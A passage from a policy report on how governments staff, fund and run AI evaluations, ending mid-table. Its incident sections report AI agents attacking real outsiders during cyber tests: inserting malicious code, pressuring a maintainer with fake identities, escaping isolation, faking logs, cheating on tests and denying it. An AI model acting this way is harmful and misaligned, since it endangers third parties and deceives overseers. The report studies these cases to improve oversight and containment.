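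CAISI has much less money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of Congress who wanted more money for NIST, puts the agency's current funding at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million is for CAISI. The Institute for Progress adds half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million. It also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, 28 technical employees would use up all of the $10 million from Congress.

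The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million to do everything in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The institute is campaigning for a bigger budget, but its higher figure is close to what Britain spends. The president requested $27 million for 2027. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, November 2026) still gave CAISI's annual allocation as $10 million. By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but almost the same tasks.

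### Why ordinary public employment does not work well

AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year. This is high for the British civil service, but many of these staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

AISI's pay ceiling is equivalent to about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington, and American rules allow higher pay for some senior scientists. So low pay ceilings cannot be the main reason CAISI is so much smaller than AISI, and its small budget matters more. Pay ceilings probably still hurt CAISI more than AISI, because CAISI also recruits in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

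Hiring is also slow. NIST has advertised a CAISI job under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual selection procedure, and gave a "severe shortage of candidates" as the reason. New staff have little job security, so few researchers will give up a company salary to join. According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), most employees of the American institute were still on probation in February 2025 because the institute was new, and the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government.

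Some AISI staff describe their work as a "tour of duty". Researchers may find it easier to accept giving up company pay for two years than for a whole career. But people who leave take their knowledge with them. If the only engineer who understood a cyber test has gone, her successors may not know why it excludes certain answers. A body that relies on short stays therefore also needs a core of permanent staff.

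Secondments help a little, since other federal agencies can lend staff to CAISI without charge and universities can lend researchers under a separate law. The Institute for Progress considers these arrangements stopgaps that are too small even for the limited version of CAISI. An agency that lends a cyber specialist may also want her back during a large attack, when CAISI needs her most.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues for bringing outside experts into government for short periods during a crisis. Federal hiring usually takes months, and keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on competitive salaries would cost too much. Using temporary experts makes sense for emergencies, provided the government has agreed terms with them and vetted them beforehand. Some of the best experts would probably come from AI companies, perhaps including the company whose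 model caused the emergency.

### Germany's proposal for a state-owned company

Germany has stricter pay rules than Britain. Public-sector collective agreements set most federal salaries, and the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a ban on preferential treatment, stops organisations that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues, like Bitkom, want to make the new institute a limited company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky research projects and has had its own law since 2023.

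As a company, the institute would not be bound by the collective agreements in the same way as an authority, but the ban on preferential treatment would still apply, so it would also need a legal exemption. SPRIND's law lets the company decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons. Parliament wanted SPRIND to be able to negotiate quickly and make binding offers, since good candidates may not wait for a ministry to consider their salaries.

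The second part of the mechanism is a flexible budget. German budget law allows some organisations to carry money into later years and move it between approved purposes. SPRIND can do this with 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation. If the institute had the same right and the €75 million a year that Bitkom wants, it could carry over up to €22.5 million. If it had not found a chemistry team by December, for example, it could keep the salary money for the following year instead of rushing to spend it on something less useful.

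Bitkom also wants at least €100 million for the first two years, which the government would release only as the institute recruited leading specialists, starting with a technical director with an international reputation. This condition would prevent the institute from spending a large budget on mediocre staff, but it could also put off good candidates, who might reasonably want a secure budget before they leave another job.

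Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that these freedoms would depend on the law accompanying the company, and they leave open whether an ordinary public authority could have similar ones. Britain's experience suggests that it could, because AISI got its better salaries as part of a ministry. If the German parliament founded the company without the pay exemption, the change would be nearly pointless.

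Higher pay could also cause trouble with the two agencies that now supply the core team. An engineer at the Federal Office for Information Security might find that a colleague at the institute earns far more for similar work. She would probably apply to work there, and her agency would lose someone it needs for its own cyber work. This would harm the German state as a whole, even if the institute gained, so recruitment should focus on people outside government.

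The company would also not be independent of ministers, because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. This helps democratic control, but unless the company's articles limit these powers, a minister could try to influence a test result. Bitkom adds that the institute would need a legal basis for access to classified material. The pay exemption is the most valuable part of the proposal, and Germany should adopt it whichever legal form it chooses for the institute.

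### Security clearance and conflicts of interest

Staff who test for weapons risks need access to secret information, which rules out some good candidates. CAISI requires every employee to be a US citizen, according to its careers page. If AISI had required British citizenship, it could not have hired the leader of its red team, who is American.

A body can limit the damage by giving secret information only to those who need it. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop weapons tests with the energy or homeland security departments, which already have the expertise. An engineer could then build the software without knowing which answer would worry a weapons specialist. But this makes mistakes more likely, because the engineer cannot easily notice when a test measures the wrong thing.

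Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because working for a company that makes frontier models is often the best preparation for testing them. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and other senior researchers there come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was expected to reach $900 billion. Few people would give up a stake that could grow that much, so a body that requires staff to sell such stakes will lose some candidates.

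Kalkar and colleagues support a milder rule that bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in it. This rule doesn't address future employment. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to treat the company favorably now. A waiting period before testers could join a company they had examined would help, but it would also make a two-year tour of duty less attractive.

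Testers and developers often know each other socially and think about risk in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that this could produce a "monoculture", in which both groups overlook the same problems. In Washington, the concern may instead be that company ties keep people out. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI and then changed its mind. Excluding everyone with a company background would leave too few people to choose from. A better remedy is to mix them with academics, intelligence staff and specialists from hospitals or banks, who move in different social circles and worry about different risks.

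### What a body can buy from outside

A government can pay contractors for particular jobs, such as building a copy of a hospital network for a cyber test. The Institute for Progress proposes a budget for contracts and grants equal to about a tenth of CAISI's staff and overhead costs. AISI offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Because the government pays, the contractor has little reason to please the developer, unless the developer is also a customer.

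The United States also has federally funded research centres, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Universities, non-profits or companies run these centres for the government under long contracts. The centres can pay more than the civil service and employ people with security clearances, so they are well suited to testing for weapons risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory for the Commerce Department alongside a stronger CAISI. A new laboratory would take time to build, so existing centres are more useful for the next year or two.

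A foundation could also raise money from industry and philanthropists to support NIST. The Institute for Progress favors this as a way to fund fellowships and partnerships. But if an AI company paid for a fellow who then tested its model, CAISI would have the conflict of interest that public testing is supposed to avoid. The foundation could reduce this problem by giving donors no say in who the fellows are or what they work on.

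Private evaluators usually work for the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees', and Anthropic then started an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. Such evaluators may see more than government testers, but the developer chooses them, usually pays them, and can influence what they publish. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could try another. An evaluator that wants another contract has a similar reason to be lenient.

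### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a public authority approves to check AI systems against set requirements. Several American states have passed laws on these organisations or similar audits. California's law of September 2026 lets them apply for official approval but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut will approve up to five in a pilot scheme. Illinois goes furthest and will require large frontier developers, from 2028, to undergo an annual audit of catastrophic risks by auditors who are financially independent of them. Bills in Congress would give CAISI or the Commerce Department a licensing role.

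Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund but not choose who tests them. A separate administrator would invite test plans from approved organisations, compare the organisations' expertise and prices, and assign the work. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a more lenient one. The fund would pay for completed stages of the work, whatever the result. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more faults and could not sell the company advice on fixing them.

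Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and companies that sell shares to the public fund the board that oversees their auditors. These precedents show that industry can pay for scrutiny without choosing who carries it out. They are weaker evidence that AI tests would be good, because the methods for drug trials and company accounts are much more settled than those for AI evaluation.

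The plan also requires an authority to approve evaluators, a fund administrator, institutions to certify staff and check methods, and someone to settle disputes. Most of these do not exist yet. Its four authors all work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from a larger market for it, but their funding model still seems clearly better than letting developers choose and pay their own testers. A small country could start with just the fund and a public list of qualified evaluators.

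Outside organisations seem most useful for testing applications, because no national institute could test them all alone. An outside organisation could examine the surgery's booking assistant, for instance, with the supplier paying through the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the finding to that version and use, so a hospital that added the same assistant to its emergency department would need another evaluation.

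### What a government cannot hand over

A government has to decide for itself which risks matter and what to do about a bad result. A contractor can report that a model helped volunteers plan a chemical attack, but only ministers or a regulator can decide whether to warn hospitals or restrict the model. Kalkar and colleagues similarly treat findings as evidence for public authorities and leave the choice of risks to lawmakers.

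Only government bodies or contractors with clearance can run tests that involve secret questions about weapons. The government also needs enough technical staff of its own to write a good contract and check the results, just as it does when it relies on another country's tests. CAISI could use contractors to get more testing out of its $10 million, but its staff of perhaps a few dozen would struggle to check the work of many contractors.

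Finally, the government has to keep control of the evidence. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to supply data from its automated system. When state auditors asked for records, the agency could not provide credible and complete data in time, which delayed later audits. An evaluation body can avoid this by requiring in every contract that the contractor hand over the prompts, the model's answers and the test software along with the final report. Its own engineers can then rerun the test on the next model, even if the contractor has gone to work for the developer.

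## Computing, test software and containment

An engineer rerunning a contractor's test needs equipment as well as the files. A laptop and a login to the developer's servers may be enough to check a chat assistant, but testing an agent that attacks computer networks requires isolated machines, a network for it to attack, a lot of computing time, and a way to stop everything quickly.

### The equipment

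When an evaluation body tests a closed model, most of the computing takes place on the developer's servers. The body sends in text and usually pays for the answers by the token. A few hundred exam questions cost little, but testing agents costs more because they read and write far more text. Attempts at AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network used up to 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) values the model access for a short study of one incident at OpenAI at roughly $400,000, or 4 per cent of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. OpenAI gave METR, an American non-profit once called ARC Evals, that access for free. A public body that regularly accepted such gifts might find it awkward to publish bad news about the giver.

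AISI has released a free program, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise enough. Giving agents less computing time would also save money, but it can make a model look weaker than it is.

An evaluation body needs its own computers to run models that anyone can download, to retrain models, and to test models on secret questions. The AI Security Institute's priority access to Britain's public supercomputers helps with this work, but not with closed models unless the developer hands over the weights.

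The connection to a developer's servers also needs protection, especially if it gives access to a version of the model without safeguards. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends narrow permissions and short-lived logins that staff can revoke quickly.

For cyber tests, evaluators build ranges, which are simulated networks with machines to break into and data to find. When UK AISI tested an early version of Mythos, its ranges had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. It plans ranges with active monitoring and a defence that responds during the attack.

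Tests that involve classified questions about weapons need a classified facility, with cleared staff and a network separate from the internet. The evaluator has to bring a copy of the model into the facility or use a company server approved for classified information.

Every test needs a log of the prompts, the model's answers, the commands an agent ran and the settings. The log must be kept where the agent cannot access it. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had researched how to edit or delete their own records and had developed working ways to fake some entries.

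### How Inspect is organised

AISI released *Inspect*, a free software framework for testing language models, in May 2024. Inspect divides a test into parts that a tester can change separately. An evaluation body could use it to test whether the surgery's booking assistant respects the opening hours.

The tester first writes a dataset of, say, 30 messages from imaginary patients, each with the correct outcome. One patient asks to see the nurse on Sunday, when the surgery is closed, so the correct outcome is no booking. The solver is the procedure that takes the model from the message to its answer. Here it gives the model the surgery's instructions and the message, and lets it use a calendar. The scorer then compares the calendar with the correct outcome. It can also use a second model to judge whether the reply was polite. The dataset, solver and scorer together make up the task.

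The calendar is fake and sits in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so no real patient loses an appointment. The model usually stays on the developer's servers. It sends a request, such as "book Sunday at 10", and Inspect carries it out in the sandbox and returns the result to the model. *Sandboxing*, a chapter of AISI's Inspect manual, gives the example of a tool that lets a model run typed commands, which could do real damage if run on the tester's own machine.

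If the assistant gets three messages wrong, it scores 90 per cent. The tester can then read the three conversations in the log. She might find that two bookings were real mistakes and that the third failed because the fake calendar showed the wrong month. She can correct the calendar and run the task again, or run it on another model.

UK AISI distinguishes three aspects of isolating an agent: the tools it gets, its ability to break out of the sandbox into the host machine, and its access to the network. A sandbox can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Information can also leak into a sandbox. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, an agent on its research platform worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures.

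Free test software saves a body with few engineers months of work. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* standardises the setup of cyber tests, a setup that teams had often rewritten from scratch for each new benchmark. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a library of dozens of ready-made tests that AISI built with two outside organisations. In June 2026 AISI added an *Engineering Playbook* on running evaluations at scale, and showed it to the international network in Seoul in July.

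Sharing also makes results easier to check. If Kenya and Britain both use Inspect, a Kenyan engineer can run a British test on a new model, read the log and look for mistakes. She can also replace the dataset with fraud attempts in Kiswahili and keep the rest. But a body that uses Inspect still has to pay for tokens and find people who understand the results. And if several bodies use the same ready-made test, they will all repeat its errors.

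### NIST's tests on hidden data

Another weakness of published tests is that their questions and answers may be in the internet text that developers use to train models. A model can then get a high score by reproducing answers from its training data.

NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July to avoid this problem. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, separately from CAISI. A data provider, such as a hospital with scans it cannot publish, gives NIST a dataset that others cannot obtain and a task to carry out on it. A model provider submits a model that works with NIST's standard interface. NIST runs the model on the hidden data, scores the answers and publishes the results and their uncertainty on a leaderboard. The hospital learns which models read its scans best without building a test, and the developer sees how its model compares with rivals on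 the same data.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the programme's first three tasks, which all involve analysing images. They come from quantum science, genomics and public safety, where the model has to recognise events in video. The programme started with results from a single model. NIST will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase while it works out its procedures, but hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

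Keeping test questions hidden is a good way to prevent memorisation, but outside researchers cannot look for mistakes in questions they cannot see. The international network learned that *The Waste Land* was out of copyright in Canada because Canadians read the prompt. A similar error in a hidden dataset could go unnoticed for years. NIST could reduce this risk by letting a few independent experts inspect each dataset.

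The secrecy of the test questions also depends on where the model runs. If a developer hands its model to NIST, the questions stay with NIST. A company that refuses to release its weights might instead offer a connection to its own servers, where it could keep the questions. NIST's *FAQs* promise to protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is sensitive but not classified, so AITE is unsuitable for classified weapons tests.

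Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. NIST also warns that performance on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones. For now, AITE is more useful to the owner of a particular dataset than to a minister who wants to know how capable a model is in general.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 AISI compared a new cyber range with an older one in 122 runs using seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

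In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. AISI publishes its finding that models cheat in all its cyber evaluations |
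| 25 to 28 July | Agents in AISI's test act against outsiders |
| 28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual traffic. Within about an hour AISI ends the runs and isolates the machines |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its incident report |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most evaluations |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate studies of the model's behaviour |

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These figures suggest a real difference between the models, but the nine runs were not entirely independent, because one agent left messages, accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. If AISI had wiped everything clean between runs, the count for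 Mythos 5 might have been lower.

AISI responded quickly on 28 July. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI also cut off all its users from the tested models that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. But the agents had begun acting on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. The alarm went off because one agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

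### What went wrong

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, because they needed to download tools and the institute wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, but they had no need to because the network was open.

Some tasks were also faulty. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the test. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. This seems plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the test in some runs where they had everything they needed.

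AISI had no dedicated monitor for the runs. Its general security system detected the traffic afterwards, whereas a live monitor could have blocked the first unsanctioned action. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The most serious failure was probably one of management. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It must have been collecting evidence of cheating in its cyber tests for some time before it published the results on 21 July. OpenAI's disclosure the same day gave it another reason to stop and check, although four days is a short time to redesign a test, and OpenAI's agents had got past restrictions that AISI's agents never faced.

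AISI said it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". The discovery was valuable, but "controlled" is rather generous, because AISI did not control what happened to the maintainer, who did not know they were part of a test.

### The changes and the October follow-up

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI, with help from the NCSC, has made the three changes it promised in August. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. A monitor watches each run and can flag or block actions outside the test. AISI also redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and it promised extra checks that each task has a legitimate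 solution.

The institute also looked for older cases. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such checks should have been routine, because an evaluator who reads the log of an agent behaving badly in March has a chance to fix the test before July.

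In the October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to establish why Mythos 5 acted as it did. They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, so that no outsider could be harmed, and ran the model in it. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

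The second result matters most for containment, because a model that can give the right answer about whether people are real and still attack needs a barrier it cannot cross. A clearer instruction might have solved the problem if the model had simply been confused. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

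Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result by pointing out that the model thought the scenario wasn't real. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

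### How much realism does a test need?

Other testers have lost control of agents in different ways. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations built by one private partner. In the partner's tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched its records, including a closer review of 9.2 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

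At OpenAI, agents got past restrictions that should have kept them off the internet. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) argued that the most capable models may need test environments with no connection to the outside.

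OpenAI has since moved towards this. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world" for training and testing, then using OpenAI's strongest models to attack it. The problems it lists include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, so even an environment designed to be offline needs repeated testing.

The argument for giving an agent an open internet connection is that real attackers have one. They download tools, search for information about a company and write to its employees. An agent that cannot do these things may fail at a task that a criminal could easily complete with the same agent online, and the government would then underestimate the danger. A model may also behave differently in a sealed environment if it detects that the environment is artificial.

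Most of the realism in a test does not require the live internet. An evaluator can keep local copies of the tools an agent is likely to need and the websites it might search. Volunteers or other models can play employees. This costs money, and the copies will miss something, perhaps an unusual tool that the agent would have found online in seconds. Staff can check and add a missing tool if it affects the result, but they can't undo an attack on a stranger by an agent with live internet access.

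An evaluator may still need live internet access for a few questions, such as how an agent handles a website that changes every hour. It could then allow a short list of addresses, have a monitor approve anything the agent sends out, and keep a person ready to cut the connection. AISI's new rule that staff must justify internet access is sensible because it still allows such tests. A total ban would be simpler, but evaluators would learn less about agents whose selling point is internet use.

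A small evaluation body should be more cautious than AISI. If it has no security team working at night, it should leave tests of unrestricted hacking agents to larger partners. It can still test a booking assistant on a fake calendar, which requires much less protection. For riskier work, it can start with the free Australian guidance, which recommends listing the ways an agent could misuse its tools and network access, keeping permissions to a minimum, and practising the emergency shutdown before the test begins.

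### Duties to people outside the test

The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and neither had the member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a secure environment. Both helped AISI without pay, and one of them faced pressure from invented people while doing so.

An evaluator's first duty to such people is to keep its agents away from them. If that fails, it should promptly tell them what the agent did, which messages it sent and what they should delete. It should not wait for the full investigation, because malicious code can do damage in the meantime. It should also remove what the agent left behind and pay for any loss, including the hours a volunteer spends checking a project. The public should learn of serious cases, without details that would help attackers.

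AISI met several of these duties. Before publishing its report, it notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform affected users. It contacted other affected parties and published its account within a week. The report does not mention compensation. AISI may have thought compensation unnecessary because it found no harm, but a standing promise to pay would let future victims count on compensation and give the institute a financial reason to be careful.

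The same duties should apply to private evaluators. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, more than two months after AISI's report. In these events, agents from an evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. Epoch is a research organisation and could recognise what had happened and write about it, which a village school with a similar website probably could not have done. Governments that buy tests from outside companies could put these duties into the contract, and authorities that approve independent verification organisations could make them a condition of approval.

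### Who inspects the inspector

AISI investigated its own incident, and Anthropic studied the behaviour of its own model. To their credit, both published uncomfortable findings. But AISI was created partly because companies should not assess themselves, and the same objection applies to an institute that investigates its own mistakes.

In August AISI said it planned to work with METR on an independent review and was still discussing the scope. No result had appeared by early December. METR's investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what a review could look like. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment and stated whether OpenAI had removed anything important from their report. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more.

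However, that investigation did not cover how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to change. A review of AISI should cover both. Outsiders know a good deal about what Mythos 5 did, but much less about who approved the internet access, when anyone last reviewed that decision, and whether any staff objected.

METR also has limits as a reviewer. It is small, it tests models for the same developers as AISI does, and Anthropic has also asked it to investigate the incidents at Anthropic's evaluation partner. Its staff understand agents very well, but some of the people who review evaluators should come from outside this professional circle.

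The NCSC is better placed to check networks, logins and emergency shutdowns, and it could do so every year and before any unusually risky test. But it is part of GCHQ, whose director advised AISI's predecessor, so the public would not see it as fully independent. It would be sensible for the NCSC to carry out the technical inspections and for outsiders to review serious incidents and report to Parliament as well as to ministers. The NCSC should also have the power to stop a test. On 28 July, AISI alone could make that decision, and only after its own security team had noticed the problem.

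## How a test before release is carried out

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos model in enough detail for outsiders to follow most of it. It gives the tasks, the comparison models and the number of runs. AISI received a newer version of the model within weeks, and it got different results.

### Choosing the question and the tasks

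"Cyber attack" is too broad to test, so testers have to narrow it to a question they can test, such as whether a model that already has access to a small company's network could take over the network without human help. They should also agree in advance which result would justify a warning, because almost any score can look alarming or reassuring afterwards.

UK AISI tested Mythos on two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, an agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. The challenges go from beginner to expert level, which AISI says typically requires more than ten years of experience. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, so AISI also used ranges, where the agent has to combine many skills. One range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Another, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

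If time is short, testers have to use existing tasks, which may be too easy to separate the strongest models. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Zero Energy clearly separated Sol from the two newer models, but it may already be too easy for the next model.

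Hurried testers may also choose tasks after seeing some of the results. CAISI avoided this in its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, by committing to its benchmarks beforehand. The choice of benchmarks mattered a lot. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's, some of which were not public, it performed like one released eight months earlier.

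### Finding something to compare with

A test score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a result from people or earlier models on the same tasks. Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, whereas no model had completed any of them before April 2025. On The Last Ones, Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Testers can run earlier models before the new one arrives, but comparing them is only fair if every model gets the same tools, instructions and computing limits. Fewer runs also make a model's average less certain. AISI gave Mythos, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten long attempts each at The Last Ones, but gave several older models only five.

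A human baseline takes longer. AISI estimates that a specialist would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Checking that estimate with ten specialists would take 200 hours of their time, and none of them could take the same test again because they would already know how to get in. Nobody can organise that after an unreleased model has arrived. If the estimate is wrong, the ranking of the models still holds, but claims about how much expert work a model can replace do not.

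CAISI also combines scores from several benchmarks into one rating, using a method from school exams. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and the method estimates both from the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. The rating helps track general progress, but it weights five fields equally, including mathematics, so a minister worried about hospital networks should look at the cyber result separately.

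### Getting the model's best performance

Testers first need to check that the model is working properly. CAISI did this by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a set of difficult science questions. A team in a hurry might skip this check and conclude that the model is weak when a setting is wrong.

The next step is elicitation, which for a cyber test usually means switching off the safeguards, supplying hacking tools, and letting the agent replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary so that it can keep working. It may also mean letting the model answer more than once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated answers improved results on all five benchmarks where it measured this, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic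 questions, the improvement was 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not.

Testers should give the model the feedback a real user would have. A hacker finds out immediately whether a stolen password works, but someone making a poison from a chatbot's instructions may not find out about a mistake until much later, if at all.

It is hard to know when to stop improving the set-up. One reasonable rule is to stop when further changes no longer help on a few practice tasks, which should be separate from the tasks that count. If the team runs out of time before then, it should report the score as a minimum.

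A single run can take hours. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Testers can run many attempts at once if the developer's servers allow it. Otherwise they have to make fewer attempts or cut each one short.

### Reading what the agent did

After the runs, testers have to check how the agent got its score. For example, an agent might find the hidden string in a file that a tester left behind, without breaking into anything. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked, so testers have to read the transcripts rather than rely on the model's answers. A model may also recognise that it is being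 tested and behave differently.

Faulty tasks can lower a score, as the misnamed file did in the international network's exercise, or raise it. On Zero Energy, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Testers who find such an error should correct it and repeat the runs, or at least report the error next to the score.

A small team cannot read all of an agent's work. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps testers follow that work and decide which parts to examine closely. Because the main conclusion depends on the successes on the hardest tasks, the team should read all of those and a random sample of the rest. If it checks only the results that surprise it, it will tend to correct errors that contradict its expectations and miss errors that fit them.

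Some faults will remain when the time runs out, but readers can allow for them if they know about them. CAISI left one benchmark out of its DeepSeek cost comparison because of technical problems with another model's run. It also marked DeepSeek's cyber score as an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

### How certain is the result?

In an invented test, a model tries 100 different hacking tasks once each and solves 30. If the attempts are independent, the usual formula for the 95 per cent margin of error is

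1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

The success rate is therefore 30 per cent, give or take about 9 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

When a model fails every attempt, the margin of error must be calculated differently, because this formula would give zero. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who tried a thousand times would succeed about 30 times on average.

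Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of its 41 Chrome tasks. By the same rule (3/n), it might still succeed on up to about 7 per cent of similar weaknesses. The rule can also estimate the highest likely failure rate of a model that succeeded every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. The rule gives 25 per cent, which is slightly too high for so few runs.

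Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because a model that can use a certain trick will probably solve the task every time, while one that can't will keep failing. To estimate the equivalent number of independent runs, testers can divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 400 runs are equivalent to about 73 independent runs.

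| Invented test with a 30 per cent success rate | Total runs | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
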